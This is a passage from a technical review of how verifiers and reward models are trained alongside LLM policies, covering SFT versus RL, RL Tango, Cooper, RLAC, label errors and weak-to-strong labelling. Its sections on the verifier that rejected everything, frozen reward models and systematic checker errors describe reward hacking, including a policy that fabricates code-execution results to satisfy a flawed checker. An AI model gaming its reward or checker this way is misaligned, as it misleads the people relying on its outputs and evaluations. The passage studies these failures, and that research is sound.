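The wider dispute about supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which *RL Tango* draws on, rests mostly on experiments with policies, not verifiers.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a policy with 11 billion parameters on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a card game, the policy had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the policy learned to answer with compass directions such as "north" and then had to answer with relative ones such as "left". Each task had a version with text alone and one with images. These are the results under the new rules, in per cent:

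| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Reinforcement learning improved every result, and supervised fine-tuning worsened every one. But the policy had some supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning began, which Chu and colleagues found it needed to produce answers in a stable format.

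The drop to 1.3% suggests that the policy kept answering "north", which is almost never right when the task calls for relative directions. A policy that had only become worse at navigation should still guess some relative directions correctly.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation with the card game and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In Sokoban, the training instructions always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test instructions replaced these names with numbers or letters. Accuracy under the new instructions soon fell to nearly zero.

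The researchers then built a fake test with instructions to use numbers, but they accepted only the original words. The policy did almost as well on it as on ordinary puzzles. It could still solve them, but it had learned to ignore an instruction that never changed in training.

The researchers fixed this by varying the instructions. In each training example, they replaced the names of the four moves with random words and stated what each word meant. The policy then followed new instructions much better, and its success on the fake test fell sharply. Varied instructions did not enable the policy to solve harder puzzles, such as larger grids with more boxes, but adding written reasoning to the training examples helped. With both changes, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks.

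This result still depended on reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues trained the supervised policy on examples of written reasoning from a model that they had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning, using only its correct responses.

Fixed instructions are also only part of the problem for verifiers. A verifier trained with a single set of instructions may fail when a developer changes the grading criteria. But when the policy changes, only the solutions change. Solutions already vary in training, so varying the instructions would not necessarily help a verifier judge a new policy.

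### Length of training and quality of examples

Supervised fine-tuning may sometimes seem to generalise worse than it can because researchers stop training too soon. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned models on about 20,000 maths solutions with long written reasoning, then tested them on other subjects. As training continued, accuracy on several of these tests first fell, then rose above its starting level.

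In one comparison, training repeatedly on a small set of examples helped more than training once on a large set, with the number of updates fixed at 640 and the batch size at 32. A 14B model scored 44.1% on graduate-level science questions before this training, 46.8% after seeing 20,000 examples once, and 59.9% after seeing 2,500 examples eight times.

*Aletheia* trained its supervised verifiers for about 50,000 examples' worth of updates and did not separately test how long supervised fine-tuning needs to run. If verifiers follow the same pattern as Ren and colleagues' policies, longer training might have narrowed the difference from GRPO. But the verifiers started from models that could already write long reasoning, so they may have had less to gain from longer training.

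The content of the examples also mattered. The 14B model's science score fell from 63.3% to 48.3% when the reasoning was removed from the same 20,000 solutions. Training on lower-quality solutions reduced the score to 38.4%. Training on written reasoning about a simple number game raised it to 53.0%, although the game has nothing to do with science. Ren and colleagues think the model learned general habits, such as checking its work and going back after a mistake. Weaker models gained less and sometimes only wrote longer answers, which is consistent with *Aletheia*, where the 14B verifiers benefited more from reasoning.

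### What reinforcement learning adds afterwards

In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) tested how much reinforcement learning adds after thorough supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3B model to diagnose failed training runs of AI models. On variants of the tasks that were absent from training, supervised fine-tuning raised the model's score from 34.0 to 85.5 out of 100, and reinforcement learning with GRPO then added 0.33 points. GRPO without supervised fine-tuning added only 3.0 points to the starting score.

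They suggest that the supervised model's remaining mistakes were too consistent to give GRPO much of a gradient. In one test set, the model got 160 of 200 tasks partly wrong, and on 95 of those it received the same score in all three attempts. The experiment was small, with 60 GRPO updates and one random seed, and the new tasks differed from the training tasks mainly in their wording and numbers.

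Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, found something similar for models that write access-control rules, which specify who may use which data. Supervised fine-tuning raised a 9B model's success rate from 2.7% to 42.9%. Five kinds of reinforcement learning then changed it by less than a percentage point. Every attempt failed on about a third of the inputs, so a pass-or-fail reward gave no gradient for them.

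A sixth kind added 4.0 points, or 15 of the 375 test cases. When every attempt failed, it showed the model which check had failed and, where possible, an example of the mistake. The model tried again with this hint, and the training adjusted the update to apply without it. Like the teacher in Wu and Raghunathan's method, the hint gives the model information during training that it won't have when it is used. The same approach might help a verifier that confidently misjudges a solution, but the experiment did not train verifiers.

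### When should stored and fresh data give the same result?

Sampling more text from a model does not create new information about what people prefer or which solutions are correct. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* therefore examines why reinforcement learning should help a policy at all, and compares two ways of using the same stored preferences.

The offline way, as in DPO, fits the policy directly to the preferences. The online way first fits a reward model and then trains the policy on fresh outputs that the reward model scores. Suppose that every reward the reward model can represent has the form

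r(x, y) = log p(y | x)

for some policy p that the developers could have trained directly. Fitting the reward model then selects the same p as fitting the policy. Reinforcement learning that rewards both high scores and variety, with equal weight, produces the policy

p*(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x) = p(y | x)

where Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the fitted policy gives two outputs probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the reward model scores them log 0.8 and log 0.2, and reinforcement learning returns 0.8 and 0.2. The reward model was only a detour.

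The proof assumes that both methods find the exact optimum and that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences. A similar result holds for DPO with a frozen reference copy if we also assume that the policy can represent the best solutions.

In practice, online training still did better. The paper reports an experiment in which policies learned to summarise posts from either stored or fresh data, using the same DPO loss. For the fresh data, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO used the best and worst. GPT-4o then compared the policies' summaries with human ones. The 1.4B policy won 49.7% of comparisons after training on stored data and 56.1% after the same number of updates on fresh data. For the 2.8B policy, the figures were 54.9% and 60.8%.

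This isolates the effect of fresh data better than *Aletheia*'s comparison of DPO with GRPO, because the loss stays the same. The improvement of about 6 points is close to the difference *Aletheia* found at 14B, but the tasks and measures are too different to treat this as confirmation. The fresh pairs may also have been easier to learn from, because they contrasted the best and worst of 25 summaries.

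*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* attributes reinforcement learning's advantage over offline training to the fact that recognising a good output is often easier than producing one. A reward model may therefore learn a simple rule from limited data. Reinforcement learning then considers only policies that do well under such rules, while offline training has to search among all the policies the model can represent.

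This argument would also favour reinforcement learning for verifiers, because comparing a verdict with a stored label is much easier than writing a sound judgement of a long proof. However, the comparison also rewards correct verdicts that rest on wrong reasoning. The proof and experiment behind this argument don't cover training on verdicts, so it extends to verifiers only by analogy.

### Supervised verifiers that generalise

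Some verifiers trained without reinforcement learning have generalised well. For example, Zhang and colleagues' generative verifiers generalised to much harder problems than those in their training data.

ThinkPRM is a stronger example because it learned from so little data. In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned reasoning models on about 1,000 written judgements, keeping only those whose step verdicts agreed with human labels from Lightman and colleagues' dataset. They used about 1% of that dataset's labels. Although the judgements were all about maths, ThinkPRM beat discriminative verifiers trained on the full dataset by 8 points on science questions and 4.5 points on programming problems.

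These results contradict the broad claim that supervised verifiers cannot generalise, but they do not show that supervised fine-tuning is as good as GRPO. ThinkPRM's advantage over the discriminative verifiers may come from its written reasoning and the models it started with. Those models had already learned to reason, either through reinforcement learning or by copying a model trained that way. A small supervised dataset may be enough to teach such models to judge solutions, even if it could not have taught them to reason.

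## What happens when the verifier and the policy are trained together?

The verifiers in *Aletheia* learned only from stored programs. In *RL Tango*, the policy and the verifier take turns training with reinforcement learning, so both the policy's outputs and the verifier's judgements are newly generated.

The policy starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Zha and colleagues first fine-tuned it on step-by-step solutions from a larger model, so that it would mark where each step begins and ends. The verifier starts from Qwen2.5-7B, a general model that is weaker at maths but accepts longer inputs. The verifier first trains alone for 40 updates, to learn the format and become reasonably accurate. After that, the policy is updated three times for each verifier update.

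### How the two models earn their rewards

The policy writes five solutions to each problem. The verifier marks every step as correct or incorrect, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. A solution with K steps earns two kinds of reward:

outcome reward = 1 if the final answer matches the answer key, otherwise 0

step reward = 1/K for a step marked correct, −1/K for a step marked incorrect

As in GRPO, the outcome advantage comes from comparing the five solutions. For the step rewards, the average and standard deviation cover all the steps in the five solutions. A token's step advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and every later one. The two then combine:

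advantage = (1 − α) · outcome advantage + α · step advantage

Suppose only one of the five solutions is right, so each wrong one has an outcome advantage of −0.5. In one wrong solution, the verifier approves the first two steps and rejects the last two. If every solution has four steps and the verifier approved half of all the steps, the normalised rewards are 1 and −1. With α = 0.1, this gives:

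| Step | Verifier's mark | Step advantage | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0 | −0.45 |
| 2 | Correct | −1 | −0.55 |
| 3 | Incorrect | −2 | −0.65 |
| 4 | Incorrect | −1 | −0.55 |

Training on the answer key alone would penalise all four steps equally. Adding the verifier's marks moves some of the penalty to step 3, where the solution went wrong.

With GRPO, α decays from 0.1 to 0.001, at which point the four advantages differ by at most 0.002. Zha and colleagues chose this schedule to reduce the risk of reward hacking late in training.

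The verifier has its own reward:

reward = (1 if the verdict on the whole solution is right, otherwise 0) + 0.8 · format score

The format score is 1 for a well-formed judgement and falls with each fault, such as a missing step. Nothing rewards the step marks themselves, although the policy depends on them.

In one example from the paper's appendix, the verifier correctly rejects a solution but puts the first mistake in the wrong step. The problem asks how many integers n make a certain square root involving log n real, and the policy wrongly answers 1,000. The verifier places the first mistake in step 11 of 17 because it reads an interval for log n as an interval for n. The first real mistake is in step 12, which gives a fraction the wrong sign. The verifier earns the full reward for a judgement like this, and the policy loses reward for a harmless step.

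### The verifier that rejected everything

Early in training, most of the policy's solutions are wrong, so a verifier that cannot yet tell which are right gets the most reward by always answering "incorrect". Zha and colleagues' verifier quickly began doing this when trained with ordinary GRPO. In *STEPWISER*, correct examples outnumbered incorrect ones, which made the verifier too lenient.

A verifier that rejects everything can also push the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose it rejects every step of two solutions, one with two steps and one with ten. Each step gets a reward of −0.5 in the short solution and −0.1 in the long one. After normalisation, these rewards become −2.24 and 0.45. Summed over the steps, they give the first token a step advantage of −4.5 in the short solution and 4.5 in the long one. Training would then push the policy towards solutions with more steps, whatever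 their quality. If the verifier approved every step, training would push the policy towards solutions with fewer steps.

To prevent the collapse, Zha and colleagues multiply the verifier's advantages by one weight for right solutions and another for wrong ones. Each weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions of that kind. With 20 right solutions and 80 wrong ones, judging a right solution counts twice as much as judging a wrong one. A moving average keeps the weights up to date as the policy improves.

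These weights reduce the imbalance but don't remove it. In the example, the wrong solutions still have twice the total weight of the right ones, down from four times. Xiong and colleagues removed the imbalance by discarding examples until the two classes were the same size, but this wastes data.

### Results against plain reinforcement learning and PRIME

Zha and colleagues trained policies for 200 updates with three reinforcement-learning algorithms, which differ in how they calculate advantages. "Alone" means that only the answer key supplied the reward. The scores are average accuracies on five maths benchmarks and on four tests of other kinds of reasoning, such as logic and code:

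| Algorithm | Maths, alone | Maths, with verifier | Other, alone | Other, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.0 | 46.1 | 57.6 | 61.1 |
| RLOO | 37.2 | 46.7 | 57.4 | 61.8 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.1 | 46.9 | 57.0 | 61.6 |

The improvement is similar for all three algorithms, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one run. Its size is less certain, because three of the five maths benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems. For example, the paper's claim that the verifier doubled GRPO's accuracy on AIME 2025 means that the policy solved six problems instead of three. On the two larger benchmarks, the gains with GRPO were 6.8 and 7.0 points.

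With the verifier, the policy matched in 60 updates what plain GRPO reached in 200. That comparison leaves out the verifier's compute. The verifier writes a judgement of every solution, and by then it had been updated about 60 times, including 40 before joint training.

After 300 updates, the policy averaged 49.5 on the maths benchmarks, compared with 44.8 for PRIME when Zha and colleagues reran it. Most of this lead comes from two small benchmarks, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, where the policy solved seven more of the 70 problems. On the two larger benchmarks, it led by 2.0 and 1.6 points. The comparison only modestly supports the claim that PRIME's supervised reward model limits its performance.

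On ProcessBench, the verifier's average was well below *STEPWISER*'s, but its results on the four parts of the benchmark, from easiest to hardest, are more informative:

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B, discriminative | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| EurusPRM-7B, discriminative | 56.6 | 43.0 | 27.3 | 26.8 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no verifier training | 36.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 32.6 |
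| Jointly trained verifier | 53.1 | 48.2 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 43.9 |

Skywork's verifier loses 50 points from the easiest part to the hardest, while the jointly trained verifier loses only 17. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes out its reasoning but has no verifier training, loses only 9. The jointly trained verifier's advantage over Qwen is largest on the easiest part. Written reasoning, rather than reinforcement learning, may therefore explain why the jointly trained verifier drops less than Skywork's.

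### Was reinforcement learning the cause?

Zha and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on a task where a program can check every step. The policy receives a list of words and has to join their last letters, one word per step. Both models started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a little supervised training on the format. There were four runs:

- When both models trained, the policy reached the highest accuracy of the four runs. The verifier kept improving, both at judging whole solutions and at judging steps.
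- When the policy stayed fixed, the verifier improved at first and soon levelled off.
- When the verifier stayed fixed, the policy made no progress for about 20 updates. It then improved but finished below the policy trained without a verifier.
- Plain GRPO, with no verifier, finished between the second-worst and the best policy, ahead of the run with the fixed verifier.

Fresh judgements were not enough to keep the verifier improving in the run with the fixed policy. It trained with reinforcement learning throughout, but it kept seeing the same kind of solutions. The comparison between the two verifiers is imperfect, however, because each was tested on its own policy's outputs.

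The run with the fixed verifier is weaker evidence that verifiers go out of date. The fixed verifier had hardly any training, so its marks misled the policy from the start, and its accuracy shifted only slightly as the policy changed. A fairer test would train a good verifier first and then freeze it. The run does show how much harm a poor verifier can do even when the answer key has most of the nominal weight. Step advantages add up over the later steps, so α = 0.1 understates the verifier's influence.

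None of these runs isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. To support their claim, Zha and colleagues needed to train the same generative verifier with supervised fine-tuning on the same fresh outputs, but they did not. PRIME's reward model differs from their verifier in its loss, but also in its starting model, its lack of written reasoning and how it divides reward among tokens.

Zha and colleagues also argue that reward hacking is harder against sampled, written judgements than against a fixed score. The schedule for α leaves this claim untested because the verifier has almost no influence late in training, when policies usually exploit a reward model. Nearly all of the policy's reward then comes from an answer key, so exploiting the verifier would barely increase it.

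### Updating the verifier in other ways

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, trained the two models together but kept a supervised loss for the reward model. Their reward model has 1.5 billion parameters, sees the reference answer and gives a score without written reasoning. After the policy writes 16 solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them for GRPO and then makes an update of its own:

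1. A rule-based checker picks out the solutions whose answers match the key, and the method takes one of them at random.
2. Another language model rewrites this solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the new answer doesn't match.
3. The reward model trains on the pair with the usual pairwise loss.

The checker is reliable when it accepts a solution, but not when it rejects one. In a test on 1,098 solutions, 96% of those it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones. Hong and colleagues therefore use it to find correct solutions and don't treat its rejections of the policy's solutions as proof of a mistake. The rewriting may also help because both solutions in a pair are likely to share the policy's current style, so the reward model has to use the answer to distinguish them.

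With a frozen copy of the reward model, training collapsed after about 120 steps, as the reward rose to nearly 1.0 while accuracy on maths problems fell. When the reward model was updated during training, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on a static test. The frozen one scored 89.4%, and the updated one stayed within half a point of 89.7%. The test therefore didn't show that the policy could exploit only the frozen one.

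Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, made the two models opponents. The verifier, which they call a critic, names one thing that is probably wrong with the policy's output, such as a false claim in a biography or a test case that a program will fail. An external validator checks only that point. If the critic has found a real error, it earns 1 and the policy 0. Otherwise the policy earns 1 and the critic 0. In the ideal version, the policy maximises its success against the critic that is best at finding its errors:

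max over policies, min over critics: average of R(x, y, c)

Here c is the point the critic raises about output y, and R is 1 if y passes the check. Both models train with DPO on newly sampled pairs, so this design has fresh judgements and policy outputs without GRPO.

Checking one point at a time takes fewer checks than checking every claim. On eight-sentence biographies, an 8B policy reached a factual precision of 88.9% with 77,000 checks using the first method, and 86.7% with 439,000 checks using the second. A policy trained against a frozen reward model reached only 72.3%.

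The third design, from *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026), uses one model as both policy and verifier and trains it on problems without an answer key. The label is often the most common answer among the model's own samples. To verify an answer, the model puts it back into the problem and checks whether it satisfies the conditions.

All three papers compare a frozen verifier with an updated one. These are the policies' accuracies, in per cent:

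| Design | Verifier's training | Test | Before training | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with reference answer | Supervised pairwise loss | Five maths benchmarks | 54.9 | 29.2 | 58.0 |
| Critic that proposes test cases | DPO | HumanEval, 164 programming problems | 91.5 | 92.1 | 93.3 |
| One model in both roles | Reinforcement learning | AIME 2025 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 18.2 |

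(For the frozen reward model, Hong and colleagues print an average of 38.9, but their five scores average 29.2.)

Updating the verifier helped with all three kinds of training, including a plain supervised loss. The sizes of the gains can't be compared because the tasks and models differ, and the gain on HumanEval amounts to two problems. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, updating the reward model prevented a severe failure, but the resulting policy scored only 0.5 points higher than the 57.5 achieved by a policy trained with the rule-based checker alone.

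The verifiers' error rates support the same conclusion. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the frozen verifier's error rate rose above 0.35 as the policy changed, while the updated verifier's fell to a level they call negligible. If errors were counted against the model's own majority answers, the low rate is weak evidence that the verifier improved, because training rewards it for agreeing with those answers. Li and colleagues also report a false-positive ratio of about 0.6, which is hard to reconcile with a negligible error rate unless it is the share of errors in which the verifier accepted a wrong answer.

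In *RLAC*, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. The policy's programs improved, which left fewer errors to find. That alone cannot explain the drop, because the trained critic's share stayed above 39% even though its policy improved more.

The results on biographies are less clear. These are the average numbers of facts per biography for a 4B policy:

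| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The policy trained against the frozen critic was slightly more precise, partly because it stated fewer facts. The other policy stated 3.8 more correct facts and 1.1 more wrong ones. Which result is better depends on how much harm a wrong fact does.

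### When the policy shapes the verifier's data

Joint training creates its own distribution shift because the verifier's training data depends on the policy's outputs. The collapse to "incorrect" is one example. The policy rarely succeeded, so most of the labels were "incorrect", and the verifier learned to predict that label instead of learning to judge the outputs.

The verifier can also get worse as the policy improves. If the policy stops confusing metres with feet, for example, the verifier no longer trains on that mistake and may gradually lose the ability to detect it. The policy could then start making the mistake again without being penalised. Singh and colleagues found a mild version of this, in which some verifiers trained on strong models' outputs became up to 3.3 points less accurate on weak models' outputs. Hong and colleagues' reward model showed no such loss on its static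 test, though its task, comparing an answer with a reference, is fairly simple.

One safeguard would be to keep some old outputs in the verifier's training data. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by combining labels from all rounds. The four joint designs instead update the verifier only on current samples.

The policy's outputs can also become less varied, since reinforcement learning favors whatever earns a reward. Li and colleagues measured this in an earlier method that trains a policy on its own majority answers, without a verifier. On AIME 2024, the policy's accuracy rose only from 10.4% to 10.8%, while the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right fell from 35.5% to 14.9%. A verifier trained alongside such a policy would get few examples of other ways to solve a problem, right or wrong.

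Their remedy is a bonus for solutions of unusual length that reach the accepted answer:

bonus = 0.05 · min( |l − μ| / σ, 2 )

Here l is the solution's length, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the accepted solutions. If the mean is 1,000 tokens and the standard deviation is 400, solutions of 400 and 1,600 tokens both earn 0.075. The full method's 16-attempt figure was 39.0% with the bonus and 28.6% without it. Length is a crude measure of variety, because a longer solution may use the same method with more words, but the result suggests that the bonus preserved some different methods.

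The most serious danger is that the verifier and the policy make the same mistake. If a policy gives the same wrong answer in 60% of its samples and the right one in 30%, a majority vote labels the wrong answer as correct, and training makes it more common. In the earlier majority-vote method, reward accuracy dropped to about 40% late in training as the policy became confident in wrong answers.

Li and colleagues guard against this by using the verifier differently depending on how many samples agree:

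- If at least 60% agree, the majority answer becomes the label for both the policy and the verifier.
- If 40% to 60% agree, the majority answer trains the policy, and the verifier plays no part.
- If fewer than 40% agree, the verifier checks the five most common answers eight times each. The most common answer that it accepts more than half the time becomes the label. If it accepts none, the method skips the problem.

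The verifier also loses more reward for accepting a wrong answer than for rejecting a right one. With these rules, the rewards stayed about 80% accurate. But the rules don't help in the example above, where a wrong answer shared by 60% of the samples becomes the label without any check, and the verifier then learns to accept it.

In *RL Tango*, an answer key prevents this kind of agreement on final answers, but not on the steps. If the policy reaches the right answer through a faulty argument, the verifier still earns its full reward when it approves every step and accepts the solution, and the policy earns step rewards for the faulty argument. The decay of α limits how long the two can reinforce each other this way.

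In *RLAC*, the critic gets no reward for agreeing with the policy, so training pushes it to keep looking for errors. But the two models start from the same base model and may share blind spots. The validator checks only what the critic points out, so the policy isn't penalized for errors the critic misses. The method also depends on the validator's verdicts. When Wu and colleagues replaced them with random ones, the policy's factual precision ended at 60.7%, slightly below the 61.9% it had before training.

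## Who labels the new outputs when there is no answer key?

A new output helps to train a verifier only if it has a reliable label, which supervised retraining uses to compute the loss and reinforcement learning uses to compute the reward. In maths and code, an answer key or a test run supplies the label, but Liu and colleagues point out that such checks rely on problems with accessible answers. Proofs, long reports, advice and research have no such answers. *STEPWISER*'s step labels don't help here because they depend on known final answers, and neither does Wu and Raghunathan's teacher, which needs a reference solution.

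Even exam questions are often hard to mark by rule. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that only 60.3% of the maths problems they analysed had a single number as the answer. Among questions from many subjects, 45.4% had answers simple enough to mark by rule.

Developers can replace the answer key with human judgments, stronger models, a second verifier, training on tasks with checkable answers, or agreement among samples. All of these methods produce some wrong labels, and the damage depends heavily on the type of error.

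### Random and systematic label errors

Suppose a random fraction e of binary labels is flipped. A verifier whose verdict is right with probability a then earns an average reward of

a · (1 − e) + (1 − a) · e = e + (1 − 2e) · a

With e = 0.2, a perfect verifier gets an average reward of 0.80, and a verifier that is right 90% of the time gets 0.74. The difference shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, which slows learning, but the correct verdict still has the highest average reward as long as e is below one half.

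Now suppose the labeller approves every proof that applies a theorem where it doesn't hold, and 10% of proofs contain this mistake. The labels are wrong as often as with e = 0.1, but a perfect verifier earns 0.9 and a verifier that misses the same mistake as the labeller earns 1.0. Training therefore rewards the verifier for missing the mistake, and a policy trained against this verifier can then exploit the error.

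Most experiments on label error train policies instead of verifiers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models random errors and predicts that a policy improves if its checker is more likely to accept a right output than a wrong one, and gets worse if the reverse is true. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of imperfect checkers and concluded that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. In one of these studies, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score on a maths test only from 75.85% to 72.02%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, so tolerance varies between models.

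Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors. They trained policies to add and subtract decimals with an exact checker, then introduced mistakes into the checker. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in one format had a similar effect, because the policy learned to avoid that format.

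Accepting wrong answers was more harmful. When the checker accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for an exact checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the policy had learned to write code-like text and make up the result of running it. Accuracy can collapse like this even when the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start.

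Systematic errors do not always cause a collapse. Gupta and Joshi report that, in an experiment with incomplete unit tests, training raised the reward on those tests by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on held-out problems. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) proposes measuring, for each task and before training begins, where a set of tests accepts incorrect programs.

For a model that learns from doubtful labels, *SIMIT* (2026) gives a useful measure:

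δ = Cov(L, M) / Var(M)

If L is 1 when the label is wrong and M is 1 when the model is wrong, then δ is the label error rate on outputs the model gets wrong, minus the label error rate on outputs it gets right. If the labels and the model are each wrong on 20% of outputs, independently of each other, δ is 0. If they are wrong on the same 20%, δ is 1, and training confirms every mistake the model already makes.

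### People as labellers

Human labelling depends on people recognising a good output even if they could not have written it. They often can't when the output is difficult, and even trained labellers make many mistakes on material they can follow. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the step labels in Lightman and colleagues' dataset are wrong.

Labelling also takes longer as problems get harder and errors subtler. An expert who runs out of time may approve a proof because it looks orderly, and such mistakes are likely to be systematic.

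Researchers often study this problem by replacing the human labeller with a small model, an approach called weak-to-strong generalisation. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which a weak model labels the data and a stronger model trains on those labels. Researchers hope the stronger model will draw on what it learned in earlier training to do better than its labeller.

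*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports one comparison in which a 1.8-billion-parameter model was 83.8% accurate and a 14-billion-parameter model was 93.4% accurate when both were trained on true labels. The stronger model could lose that 9.6-point advantage if it merely copied the weaker one. To avoid this, the paper has the stronger model label the questions it appears able to answer and uses corrected labels from the weaker model for the rest. The method works only if the stronger model can identify which questions it can answer correctly.

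*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) explains why collecting more labels may not help. If the weak labels are biased, a model trained on them does not approach the true answer as the dataset grows. For example, if a labeller overrates long proofs by 0.1 points, the average of a million labels for long proofs will still be 0.1 points too high. Mixing in data from an easier task doesn't generally fix this, because that data has its own bias.

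These results may not carry over exactly to people, because a small model's mistakes come partly from the same kind of training as the large model's, while a human expert may make quite different mistakes.

### A stronger model as labeller

A stronger model can label far more outputs than people can, provided it judges them well. Su and colleagues tested this on questions whose expert-written reference answers were too irregular for rule-based checking. A 7B policy wrote four answers to each of 40,000 questions as it changed during training. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared each answer with the reference, which gave 160,000 labels. The researchers then trained a 7B verifier on these labels by supervised fine-tuning.

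The larger model's verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.86 for maths and 0.88 for the other subjects (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But both models were given the reference answer. Su and colleagues note that judging an answer without one is typically harder, because the judge has to find the first mistake on its own.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tests that harder task by asking models to judge proofs that experts have already marked. These are the results, in per cent:

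| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5 | 55.2 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

Even the strictest judge accepted more than a quarter of the invalid proofs, and it gave the wrong reasons for about a quarter of its correct rejections. Models that were better at writing proofs weren't always better at judging them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than Qwen3.5 at writing proofs on both of the benchmark's problem sets but rejected far fewer invalid proofs.

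A model's reliability as a labeller also varies with the material. In *ProofVerifier* (2026), people checked a model's labels for proofs. They agreed with 87% of the labels in one group of about 20 proofs and 50% in another.

The checking procedure can matter as much as the model. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a test with 10 invalid and 11 valid proofs. Judges with a plain prompt missed all the planted flaws. A system that checked each step strictly found the flaw in all 10 invalid proofs but accepted only 8 of the valid ones. One of its rejections occurred because the human expert had assumed that certain matrix entries were positive, as they usually are, while the system applied the formal definition, which allows them to be zero.

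A strict judge can supply fairly reliable examples of correct proofs. In *QED* (2026), a system for research-level mathematics, a GPT-5.5 verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. But 17 is a small sample. A judge whose acceptances were wrong 16% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 17 right. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct, so the rejections may be less reliable as labels.

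Stronger labellers do not always train better models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that an 8B model sometimes learned more from a weaker model's labels than from a 70B model's. The paper suggests that the 70B model's labels may have been too systematic, but it also offers other explanations.

### A second verifier checks the criticisms

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) set out to replace human labels gradually. Their verifier reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. The method assumes that checking a specific criticism is easier than finding the flaw.

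Training began with human labels and proceeded as follows:

1. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs. A language model wrote and revised proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them.
2. They trained the verifier with GRPO. A well-formed judgement earned 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's.
3. Mathematicians rated the verifier's written criticisms. The researchers used these ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier, which judges whether the criticisms are real and justify the score.
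4. They continued training the verifier with its reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating. A correct score of 0 with an invented flaw could earn 1 before this change, but earns 0 if the meta-verifier detects the invention.
5. They trained a policy to write proofs, starting from the verifier's weights and using the verifier's scores as the reward.
6. The new policy's proofs became training data for the next verifier. That verifier started from a model that combined the skills of the previous verifier and policy, and the cycle began again.

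The policy also had to review its own proof. Its reward was

0.76 · (proof's score) + 0.24 · (accuracy of its own score) · (quality of its review)

If the verifier gives a proof 0, the policy receives no reward for claiming that the proof is perfect, but it can receive 0.24 for correctly identifying the flaw. A correct proof with an accurate review receives 1.

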